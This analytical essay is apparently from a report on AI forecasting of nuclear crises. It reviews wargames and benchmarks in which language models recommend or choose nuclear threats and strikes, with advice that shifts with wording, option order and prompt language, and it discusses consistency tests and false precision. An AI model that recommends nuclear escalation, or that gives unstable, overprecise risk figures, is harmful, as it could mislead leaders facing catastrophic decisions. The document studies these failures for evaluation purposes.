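| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the scale makes this difficult to judge. All 11 conventional actions lie between 3 and 100. A limited border probe scores 50 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a model that predicted the probe when its opponent chose war was still within 50 points. Nuclear actions are mostly at least 75 points apart, so a model usually had to name the exact action to be counted as accurate. The share of accurate forecasts therefore depends partly on how many turns stayed conventional. A better standard would be a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. A model that can't beat that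 rule has shown no insight into its opponent.

The worst errors came at the most important moments. In one game, GPT-5.2 had for many turns threatened more than it carried out. On turn 19, Gemini noted this pattern and predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident then escalated these to all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won.

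All of these forecasts were about other language models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. This seems right about B's president, unless the president relies on a similar tool. The games are more informative about A's own tool. If it tends to recommend nuclear threats whenever it is losing, the staff would want to know before a crisis.

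### Why the models escalated

Earlier studies had also found that models escalate. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported this tendency in several models playing through simplified conflicts. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

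The models in those studies are now far out of date, but Lamparth and colleagues' design is still the right one for comparing models with people. The gap between Payne's 95% for models and the 9% for people in Schneider and colleagues' game doesn't show that models are ten times as warlike as humans, because the games had different rules and scenarios. Human players in SIGNAL used nuclear weapons in 73% of their games.

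In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear-weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. They had AI models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The two sides avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red some new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

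League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, but that is enough to show that it differed from Payne's. If the true rate of nuclear use in their first version had been 95%, the chance of three runs in a row without it would have been about 1 in 8,000. The runs don't show which difference mattered, because League and Dawson left the players' aims open and also let them invent moves, while Payne's models picked from a menu.

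| | Players set their own aims | The game sets an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Players describe their own moves | League and Dawson: no war | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
| Players choose from a menu | Covered by neither study | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

Payne's games fit their category only roughly. Some scenarios gave exact conditions for winning, while others mainly described how much a leader would lose by backing down. The rules also favoured escalation throughout, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was. A player that held back while its opponent did not would lose territory every turn, so human players might well have escalated too.

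Panda and Reddie suggest that the cause lies in the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and the doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the public. Training data that included only the public statements would therefore misrepresent how leaders think.

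This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. League and Dawson's models were presumably trained on much the same literature, yet they didn't escalate until Red received its objective. The game can't be the whole explanation either, because Payne's three models played by the same rules and behaved very differently. In one scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond nuclear signalling.

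Payne suspects that this restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. This training would make a model reluctant to escalate until it is about to lose. Payne could not see how OpenAI trained the model, so this explanation remains a guess. Panda and Reddie summarise Payne as saying that the training produces escalation, which is nearly the opposite.

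The explanations may also work together. Suppose a model was trained on thousands of pages about how to win a confrontation and very few about how to lose one safely. It may not draw on the pages about winning until it is told to win, and then most of its ideas would come from them. Changing either the objective or the training text would then change the result, so there would be evidence for League and Dawson's view as well as their critics'.

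League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate some of these causes. It would run one fixed version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times, covering all four combinations in the table. With 100 runs of each combination, it could reliably detect a difference as large as that between 50% and 70% nuclear use. This would show how much the aims and the menu matter for that model. Testing Panda and Reddie's explanation would also require changing the model's training data, for example by training one copy on additional histories of crises that ended in compromise. Until somebody does both, A's staff can't tell whether a tool that recommends escalation has a dangerous disposition or is responding to a badly worded question.

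### An AI Russia against NATO officers

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game that tested more directly whether a model can imitate an adversary (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). Fifteen defence attachés and other senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, which was already an old model. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard with a military escort.

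The organisers gave the model a list of Russian priorities and a weight for each institution, such as the security services and the foreign ministry. They also gave it a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The game lasted five turns. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model blocked the boarding party with armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the incident. Some attachés then wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

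The AI in Wolfe's game never made a direct nuclear threat, whereas Payne's models made them constantly. The instructions probably explain much of this difference. Payne's game rewarded escalation with territory, but Wolfe's penalised it, and Wolfe names the penalty as a likely cause of the AI's caution. An official who read only one of these studies could conclude that AI adversaries are reckless or too careful, depending on the study.

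The attachés and four Russia specialists then judged whether the AI had behaved plausibly. They found its frequent use of ambiguous and deniable pressure familiar, but thought the AI was too rational. One remarked that the real Kremlin is not always logical and measured. They also noted the absence of the sudden, disproportionate moves they associate with Russian leaders.

Expert review of this kind is good at catching factual errors. The AI offered Poland favourable terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also justified its exclusion zone with a maritime convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, does not allow one. But when specialists say that the AI's choices look Russian, they are comparing them with their own idea of how Russia behaves, which can be wrong. If American analysts had reviewed such a game in September 1962, they would probably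 have judged a Soviet player that sent missiles to Cuba unrealistic.

Wolfe recommends giving the next version of the program a profile of the leader, with triggers for humiliation and a taste for brinkmanship. The specialists would then probably find it more realistic. That would show that the designers had built the specialists' beliefs into the program, without testing whether those beliefs are true. Wolfe acknowledges that validating the accuracy of such an adversary "remains inherently difficult".

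### Circular validation

A numerical example makes the same circular reasoning easier to see. Suppose A's staff build a simulator of the crisis over the strait and assume that B uses a nuclear weapon in 5% of cases after A bombs the airfield, but the true figure, which nobody knows, is 20%.

| Simulated crises | Likely rate of nuclear use in the simulator | Gap between the assumption and the truth |
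|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% to 9% | 15 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 15 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 15 percentage points |

More runs narrow the range around the assumed 5% but don't move it closer to the real 20%. The staff now train a predictor on the 10,000 crises and test it on 1,000 new ones from the same simulator. It predicts a 5% chance of nuclear use, and about 5% of the new crises end that way. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on these crises, and no forecaster could expect a better Brier score on them, yet it understates the real danger by a factor of four. Because the new crises also came from the simulator, the test couldn't show whether the predictions hold for B.

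When a language model plays B, the assumption about what B will do is spread through the model's training and instructions, so an analyst cannot look it up and discount it as they could a typed-in "5%". League and Dawson compare it to a butcher's thumb on the scale. With the thumb there, weighing a steak a hundred times gives a precise weight that is still too high. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the simulated world. A model playing B might similarly follow the script of the Cuban missile crisis and withdraw its launchers in nearly every run. A predictor trained on those runs would assign a high probability to B backing down.

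Human players vary more, so some of their errors may cancel out. But if 50 teams of A's officers all learned about B from the same briefings, running the game 50 times won't remove the errors in those briefings.

Circularity also affects what simulations seem to prove about theories of war. Payne finds support for several well-known theories, including one that a rising power will seize an opportunity before it closes. The models reasoned this way in every game about a rising power. But their instructions described the situation as the rising power's moment to challenge the established order, and the theory was almost certainly in their training data. Payne replies that the instructions can't have determined everything, since three models with identical instructions played very differently. This is a good answer to the charge that the games were scripted, but it doesn't help much with reasoning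 that all three models shared, because the instructions could explain that reasoning just as well as the theory could.

Researchers sometimes check one simulation against another. The RUSI essay on AI and nuclear war reports that simulated nuclear use was most plausible when a state's losses were critical but did not threaten its existence, and says that tabletop exercises "corroborated" this. Agreement between simulations, like agreement between experts and a tool, adds little evidence if the same person chose the scenarios for both, or if the players had read the same books the models were trained on.

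Avoiding this circular reasoning requires evidence that the simulator's designers did not produce, and such evidence exists for the lower steps of escalation. The staff could run the simulator on the same real crises they use to score the tool, and check whether the simulator exaggerates how fast conflicts spread. League and Dawson suggest other comparisons, with human players and with the best strategies that game theory can calculate, but accept that none of them shows for certain how leaders would behave near nuclear use.

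For that last step, the staff can at least find out how much depends on their own beliefs. They could ask two groups that disagree about B to build separate simulators. One group might think B's president fears a coup, while the other thinks the president wants a place in history. If, in both simulators, bombing the airfield leads to nuclear use more often than offering terms does, A's leader doesn't have to decide which group is right. If the simulators rank the two options differently, ten thousand more runs of each won't show which ranking is right, and the leader needs better intelligence about B's president.

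## Check consistency where no right answer is known

A's staff can find some of their tool's faults immediately, without waiting to see what B does or for archives to open. Suppose an officer asks for the chance that B will raise its nuclear alert within a week, and the tool gives 70%. An hour later, with no new information, another officer asks for the chance that B will *not* raise it in that same week, and the tool gives 50%. The two figures should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so the staff can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about B.

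Consistency tests work as well for nuclear use as for mobilisations. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a study of whether models' probabilities obey the rules of probability, points out that such tests need no known answers and few resources. The tool's answer should change when the staff alter a relevant fact, but not when they repeat a question, reorder its options, reword or translate it, or add an irrelevant detail. Its probabilities for related events should also be consistent with each other.

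### The same question, five times

The largest test of this kind on nuclear questions is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026). It used 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 are about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each are about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country makes the decision and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

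In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers chose a threat, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

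All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once.

| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
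| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The 43% is compatible with fairly consistent answers, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give five identical answers on only about 44% of prompts. But a leader who asked that model once would get a less common answer about one time in seven, and would have no way of knowing that it was uncommon. Of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, 78% came on prompts that also produced non-nuclear ones.

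A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, a common default. The staff could lower it, but this can hide the problem, because a model that was almost evenly split between two options would then give the same one every time.

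Models also vary when they give advice in their own words. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and scored each pair from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. On this scale, replacing words with synonyms scores about 0.08 and changing a text's meaning scores about 0.37. All five models' answers differed by far more than synonym changes would produce, and the differences persisted at a temperature of 0.2.

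Two answers can score high without contradicting each other. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now, while the second advised opening a hotline and spending $200 million on automated ship defences. A president could do all of these things. The danger is that a president who read only one answer would miss the options in the other.

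Repetition is more useful when the tool gives probabilities, because the staff can average them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved its Brier score by 6.6%. If ten runs give probabilities of nuclear use ranging from 1% to 15%, A's leader should also know that range before hearing an estimate of 5%. But as with repeated simulations, averaging won't remove a constant bias.

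### Order, wording and language

Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options before every run, so some of the disagreement between runs may come from the order. The effect was small in the escalation scenarios. With five options, each position would get 20% of the answers if order didn't matter, and the actual shares were about 17% to 23%. But the arms-control questions had two options, and Llama picked the second one 65% of the time. A model would do this if it ignored the content of three questions in ten and took the second option.

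The researchers don't consider these effects a major concern, which is reasonable for their averages because shuffling cancels the effects out. But A's leader will see one list in one order, so the staff should ask "strike the airfield or offer terms?" and then "offer terms or strike the airfield?" in a new session.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should not change the advice either. Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 such versions of their prompt and turned the randomness off. The advice still varied about as much as it did when they repeated the same prompt at a low temperature.

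*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compared nine models' decisions across languages. The models advised a fictional country called Alpha in the last round of a board game. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its opponent doesn't. Launching wins the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation, and the instructions mention neither civilians nor morality. Each model played 30 times in each language and situation. The table gives the share of games in which each model launched.

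| Model | Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Losing | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | Winning | 100% | 97% |

A Claude model translated the prompts, so the Japanese version might differ subtly from the English. To check this, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it to write its analysis in Japanese. Sonnet launched in 37% of the games in which it was winning, compared with 93% when told to write its analysis in English. The scenario text was identical, so the translation can't explain that difference.

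In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of these games in English when it had no instruction about the language of its analysis, and in 93% when it was told to do all its analysis in English. An officer might add such an instruction to a prompt just to get a readable answer.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on that writing. The models' reasoning offers some support. In the English games it was winning, Claude Sonnet launched once in the 13 games where its reasoning used moral terms and 11 times in the 17 where it did not. But a model produces its reasons and its decision together, so this doesn't show that the moral terms caused the restraint.

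Five of the nine models launched in most games in every language, so switching to Japanese isn't a general remedy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more restrained in Japanese than in English, launched in all its French and Portuguese games. The test shows that some models' advice depends on the language as well as the crisis, but it doesn't show which language gives the right advice. A's staff will often have B's statements in B's language, so they should run the tool on the original and on a translation, then compare the forecasts.

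### Details that shouldn't matter, and facts that should

To test whether irrelevant details affect the answer, the staff could rename the sunken frigate or add a line about the weather in A's capital. If the estimated chance of nuclear use moves from 5% to 9%, and repeating the original question doesn't produce swings as large, something is wrong with the tool.

A test is harder to judge when the added detail might be relevant. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some escalation scenarios. One said that the crisis threatened the state's survival, and the other raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the strike was strategic, the two sentences increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The sentence about a strike adds nothing, because nuclear use is already on the list of options, but a threat to the state's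 survival is a good reason to give different advice. The researchers always added the sentences together, so the increase could be a fault or a sensible response.

The same difficulty arises when the benchmark changes the country being advised. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences could be prejudice picked up from news coverage, or they could reflect policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasoning and found that a quarter of the answers about China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. They declined to call the differences bias because nobody has established how large the differences ought to be.

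A's staff can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing facts that clearly raise or lower the chance of nuclear use, even if nobody knows by how much. For example, satellites might show B sending warheads to its launchers in one version of the crisis, while the launchers return to their garrisons in another. The chance of nuclear use should be higher in the first version. The staff should write down this expectation before they run the test.

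They shouldn't skip this test, because a tool that says "5%" to everything will pass all the others so far.

### Advice is not a forecast

The benchmark measures what models recommend, not what they predict. In the scenarios about building nuclear weapons, at least 99% of every model's answers advised against it, and the five answers to a prompt were almost always identical. But nine states have nuclear weapons, so a tool could sensibly advise every government against building them and still predict that one will.

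A's staff therefore cannot use the rates to estimate the chance that B will threaten nuclear use. There is also no human baseline, because the researchers did not give the scenarios to experts, who might also have changed their answers if asked five times. The fixed list of options also affects the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues reran some escalation prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

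The staff can use the same method for forecasting questions, repeating, shuffling and varying them. A single answer is as poor a guide to how a model forecasts as to how it advises. The staff will have to measure for themselves how much the forecasts vary, because a model might be inconsistent when choosing among five options and consistent when giving a probability, or the reverse.

The results apply more directly to tools that predict an adversary by playing its government and choosing its next move. If A's tool works this way, its forecast of B is a recommendation made on B's behalf. A tool that chooses a nuclear threat in two runs out of five may report a 40% chance of one, and changing the language of the prompt could change that figure.

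### Figures that don't fit together

Suppose A's staff ask four questions in separate sessions, and the tool answers as follows:

- There is a 20% chance that B puts its nuclear forces on higher alert.
- If it does, there is a 10% chance that it uses a nuclear weapon.
- If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that it uses one.
- Overall, there is a 6% chance that it uses one.

B can use a weapon either after an alert or without one, so the overall chance has to be (0.20 × 0.10) + (0.80 × 0.01), or 2.8%. The tool's 6% is more than twice that.

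None of the four figures looks absurd by itself, and the contradiction doesn't show which is wrong. Changing any one of them would remove the contradiction, but each change would have different consequences for A.

| Figure changed | From | To | What it would mean for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alert | 20% | 56% | An alert is more likely than not |
| Chance of use after an alert | 10% | 26% | Provoking an alert is very dangerous |
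| Chance of use without an alert | 1% | 5% | The absence of an alert is little comfort |
| Overall chance of use | 6% | 2.8% | The danger is about half what the tool said |

Treating the tool's probabilities as prices for bets also shows the conflict. A bettor could sell a bet that pays $100 on nuclear use for $6. At the prices implied by the tool's other answers, the bettor could then buy the same bet back for $2.80 in two parts, one on use after an alert and one on use without an alert. The bettor gains $3.20 whatever B does. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

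Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested AI forecasters this way with ten checks, including the one above. They scored each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. A forecaster fails a check if its contradiction is at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check from the example nearly half the time. Newer systems have the problem too. In the raw forecasts that Yuan and colleagues collected from GPT-5.1, the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

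A's staff shouldn't adopt Paleka and colleagues' pass mark of 0.01 unchanged. By their formula, the contradiction between 6% and 2.8% scores about 0.006, so the tool would pass. A gap of about three points is small for an election forecast, but here it means one estimate of the risk of nuclear use is about double the other. The staff could instead flag any case in which two ways of calculating the same small probability give results that differ by more than, say, a factor of 1.5.

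Testers also have to ask the questions in separate sessions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a new chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one chat, contradictions fell to 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Google's smaller Gemma 4. A model that can see its earlier answers can calculate a figure that fits them, which doesn't make the earlier answers any better. This probably also explains why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models excellent on two simple consistency measures. Both measures compare the outcomes of a single event, which a model can consider together.

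Consistency also depends on how the staff obtain a probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, one version of the Qwen model broke the rule for opposites by more than twice as much when the researchers calculated the probability from the model's first word as when they asked it to state a number.

When the staff find a contradiction, adjusting the numbers until they fit can make the forecasts less accurate. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented election. A tool gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it also makes the first figure wrong. On real questions, one simple method of reconciling the forecasts made them perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate.

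Yuan and colleagues did better by training a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before changing it. This removed most of the contradictions and improved accuracy by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the reasoning. A's staff can do something similar by hand. They may find that the reasoning for the 6% includes a submarine that could fire without any visible alert, and that the tool's reasoning for the 1% left it out. In that case, the 1% is the figure to revise.

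### What a consistent tool may still get wrong

Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared several models on two sets of questions and found correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 between Brier scores and contradictions on one check of conditional probabilities. For the check in the worked example, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. They tested few models, and better models may be both more accurate and more consistent. Greater accuracy may also cause greater consistency. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduces contradictions even without training for consistency.

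However, making a forecaster consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate in Paleka and colleagues' experiments. They point out that a forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% to every question. In the strait, a tool could put the chance of nuclear use at 5% after an alert, 5% without one and 5% overall. Those numbers are consistent even though the alert had no effect on the forecast.

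A tool's answers can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose B moved its launchers out of fear, and the staff ask the tool to judge two claims separately: "B moved them to prepare an attack" and "B moved them for some other reason". If the tool accepts both, the staff know it has made a mistake. If it accepts the first and rejects the second, both answers are wrong, but the staff can't tell from a consistency check because the answers don't contradict each other.

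A second tool may not reveal the error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of opposite claims like these to study how two models judge the same statements. In its illustration, both models accept the false claim in ten pairs out of 100. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so no consistency check can find the error.

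How often two models accept the same false claim depends on their error rates and on how much their errors overlap. If one accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept 0.5% when their errors are independent, and 5% when the first model makes every error the second does. Choosing the second model from a different company made little difference in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. By one method, pairs from the same family of models both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. By another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.

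Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84% of questions right, while the best single model got 91%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may persist as models improve. Models probably share errors partly because they learn from much of the same text.

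The staff can compare two tools' mistakes on resolved questions, as they would with the tool and the experts, but they need a suitable measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro concludes that the three act almost as a single forecaster. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Spiro counts the whole gap between forecast and outcome as error. If an event had a 30% chance of happening, two perfect forecasters would both say 30%, and both would be off by 70 points if it happened. Across many questions, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither had made a mistake.

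More tellingly, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A's staff could compare each tool's forecasts with those of a human crowd that has a better record. For example, the crowd might repeatedly give a limited strike a 20% chance when both tools give it 50%. If strikes follow in about one in five of those cases, the tools share an error.

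## Report the estimate without false precision

*False precision* means stating an estimate more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. *AI In The Line Of Fire* includes two good examples in a fictional scene where an AI called Prometheus recommends a nuclear demonstration strike to a president. Prometheus gives the strike "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness" and a 14.2% risk of escalation. A real tool could just as easily give A's leader an estimate that the conflict is "73.7% likely to stay limited".

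### How a tool arrives at 73.7%

The simplest way to get an estimate is to count runs of a simulator. If the staff run it 1,000 times and the conflict stays limited in 737 runs, the estimate is 73.7%. The decimal is meaningless, because another 1,000 runs could easily give 72% or 75%. With 100,000 runs, the margin of error falls to about 0.3 percentage points. Readers could then mistake 73.7% for a measurement of B, though it still reflects only the designers' assumptions.

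Averaging can produce the same figure. Suppose the tool combines ten models of B, whose estimates of the chance of a limited conflict are 99%, 98%, 97%, 96%, 95%, 90%, 60%, 45%, 35% and 22%. The average is 73.7%, although no estimate falls between 60% and 90%. Six estimates imply that escalation is unlikely, and three imply that it is more likely than not. A leader who hears only the average will think the estimates all indicate a moderate risk.

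A language model can produce a percentage without averaging repeated runs. If an officer asks for one, the model will usually give it, whether the evidence is 40 years of records or one satellite image. It will probably also give two decimal places if the officer asks for them.

### What more computing cannot fix

Suppose the simulator's result depends mainly on one assumption, a 30% chance that B's president interprets the bombing of the airfield as the start of a larger attack. The conflict stays limited in 31% of runs if he does and 92% if he doesn't. Overall, it stays limited in (0.30 × 0.31) + (0.70 × 0.92), or 73.7%, of runs.

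This figure is uncertain for three reasons. One is random variation between runs, which the staff can reduce as much as they like by running the simulator more times.

The estimate is also uncertain because nobody knows whether the chance of a misunderstanding is 30%. If it is 10%, the conflict stays limited 86% of the time, and if it is 60%, only 55% of the time. More runs can't narrow that range, but better intelligence about B's president could.

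The last is doubt about whether the model fits the case at all. The simulator may leave out a colonel who fires without orders, or an ally of B who joins the war. The gap between peacetime and crisis data that Messmer describes is another reason for doubt. Suppose the staff see a 20% chance that the simulator omits something essential, and have no idea what would happen in that case. Even if the 30% assumption is right, the chance of a limited conflict could then be anything from 59% to 79%. If they also allow for not knowing the true rate, the range widens to about 44% to 89%.

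Doubt about the model matters even more when the probability is very small. Suppose a simulator estimates a 0.01% chance of nuclear use, but there is a 5% chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the true chance is 2%. The overall chance is then (0.95 × 0.01%) + (0.05 × 2%), or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the simulator's estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the simulator is wrong, so a leader should ask how often such models fail before asking how many times the staff ran this one.

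### Seven ways to report ten estimates

Suppose ten analysts estimate the chance that B uses a nuclear weapon if A bombs the airfield. Their answers are 0.02%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 20%. The staff could report them in any of these ways:

| Format | What the leader hears |
|---|---|
| Unrounded average | 3.792% |
| Average to one significant figure | 4% |
| Average to the nearest order of magnitude | 10% |
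| Full range | 0.02% to 20% |
| Spread of estimates | Median 1%; four analysts at 0.5% or less, three at 5% or more |
| US intelligence term | "Almost no chance" |
| Confidence level | "Low confidence" |

Rounding to one significant figure removes the decimals, but readers could still mistake "4%" for a well-established number. Rounding to the nearest power of ten raises the average to 10% but leaves the median at 1%, because the cut-off between the two is about 3.2%. The National Academies describe a better use for orders of magnitude, which is to set extreme bounds on a probability and narrow them step by step. The staff might agree that nuclear use is less likely than 1 in 2 and more likely than 1 in 100,000, then look for evidence that would move either bound.

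A full range depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, so one eccentric analyst can make it useless. The spread is harder to distort and shows where most of the estimates lie. It takes longer to read, but a leader can still understand it within ten seconds.

The verbal terms come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts. It defines seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). These bands suit ordinary political questions, but most estimates of nuclear use fall in the lowest band or below it. A's leader would hear the same words for a 1% risk and a 5% risk, and the directive has no term for 0.1%.

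Words are much worse at conveying odds without agreed bands. In 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. Nobody had noticed the disagreement until he asked for numbers.

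Under the directive, confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, not the probability of the event. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90% forecast that comes from one doubtful informant. Analysts are told not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Specialists confuse them too, as when the Carnegie Endowment study describes the confidence levels in US estimates as a qualitative way of expressing probability. A's leader can learn from "low confidence" that the 4% is poorly supported, but not whether the true figure might be 0.4% or 40%, so the label can't replace a range.

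### Whether numbers mislead

People who distrust numerical estimates fear that readers will mistake a number for knowledge, as they may have done with the 50% estimate about Kherson. But numbers may only expose vagueness that was already there. Experiments offer some support for both views.

Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested the effects of numeric probabilities on national-security professionals in a study published in 2017. Contrary to what critics of numbers expect, participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more willing to gather further information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. Numeric probabilities may therefore be worse for the analysts who produce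 them than for the leaders who read them. These were survey experiments, so participants were not making real decisions about military action.

Friedman and other colleagues later rounded almost 900,000 geopolitical forecasts into coarse categories like those behind the verbal terms. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the lost detail was informative. This is a good argument for reporting a mobilisation forecast as 35% rather than "unlikely". It doesn't extend to nuclear use, because no forecaster has a record showing that they can distinguish a 3% risk from a 4% risk.

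The Carnegie Endowment argues for keeping numerical estimates even though participants in its study disagreed by many orders of magnitude, mainly because the disagreement exists whether or not anyone writes it down. Dropping the numbers would make work easier for analysts and officials by letting them keep ignoring how poorly anyone understands escalation. Leaders also reason about probabilities even when no one gives them figures. The study cites a history of the Cuban missile crisis by James Blight and David Welch, who found that the hawks around President Kennedy favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, while the doves favoured whatever was least likely to end in nuclear war. Both groups were comparing probabilities, but without figures it was hard to see how much they disagreed.

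Numbers can also be useful when people disagree about their size. The study calculated how much a 1% cut in the chance of each step would reduce the chance of an all-out war. If the only path to war is five steps in a row, cutting the chance of any step by 1% cuts the total by 1%, whether the analyst started from 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. With several possible paths, some steps matter more than others. The three workshops ranked the steps fairly similarly, with those from a nuclear alert upwards mattering most on average. The study notes that part of this agreement follows from how it defined the measure. The ranking was also less useful because participants struggled to think of practical ways to make the most important steps less likely.

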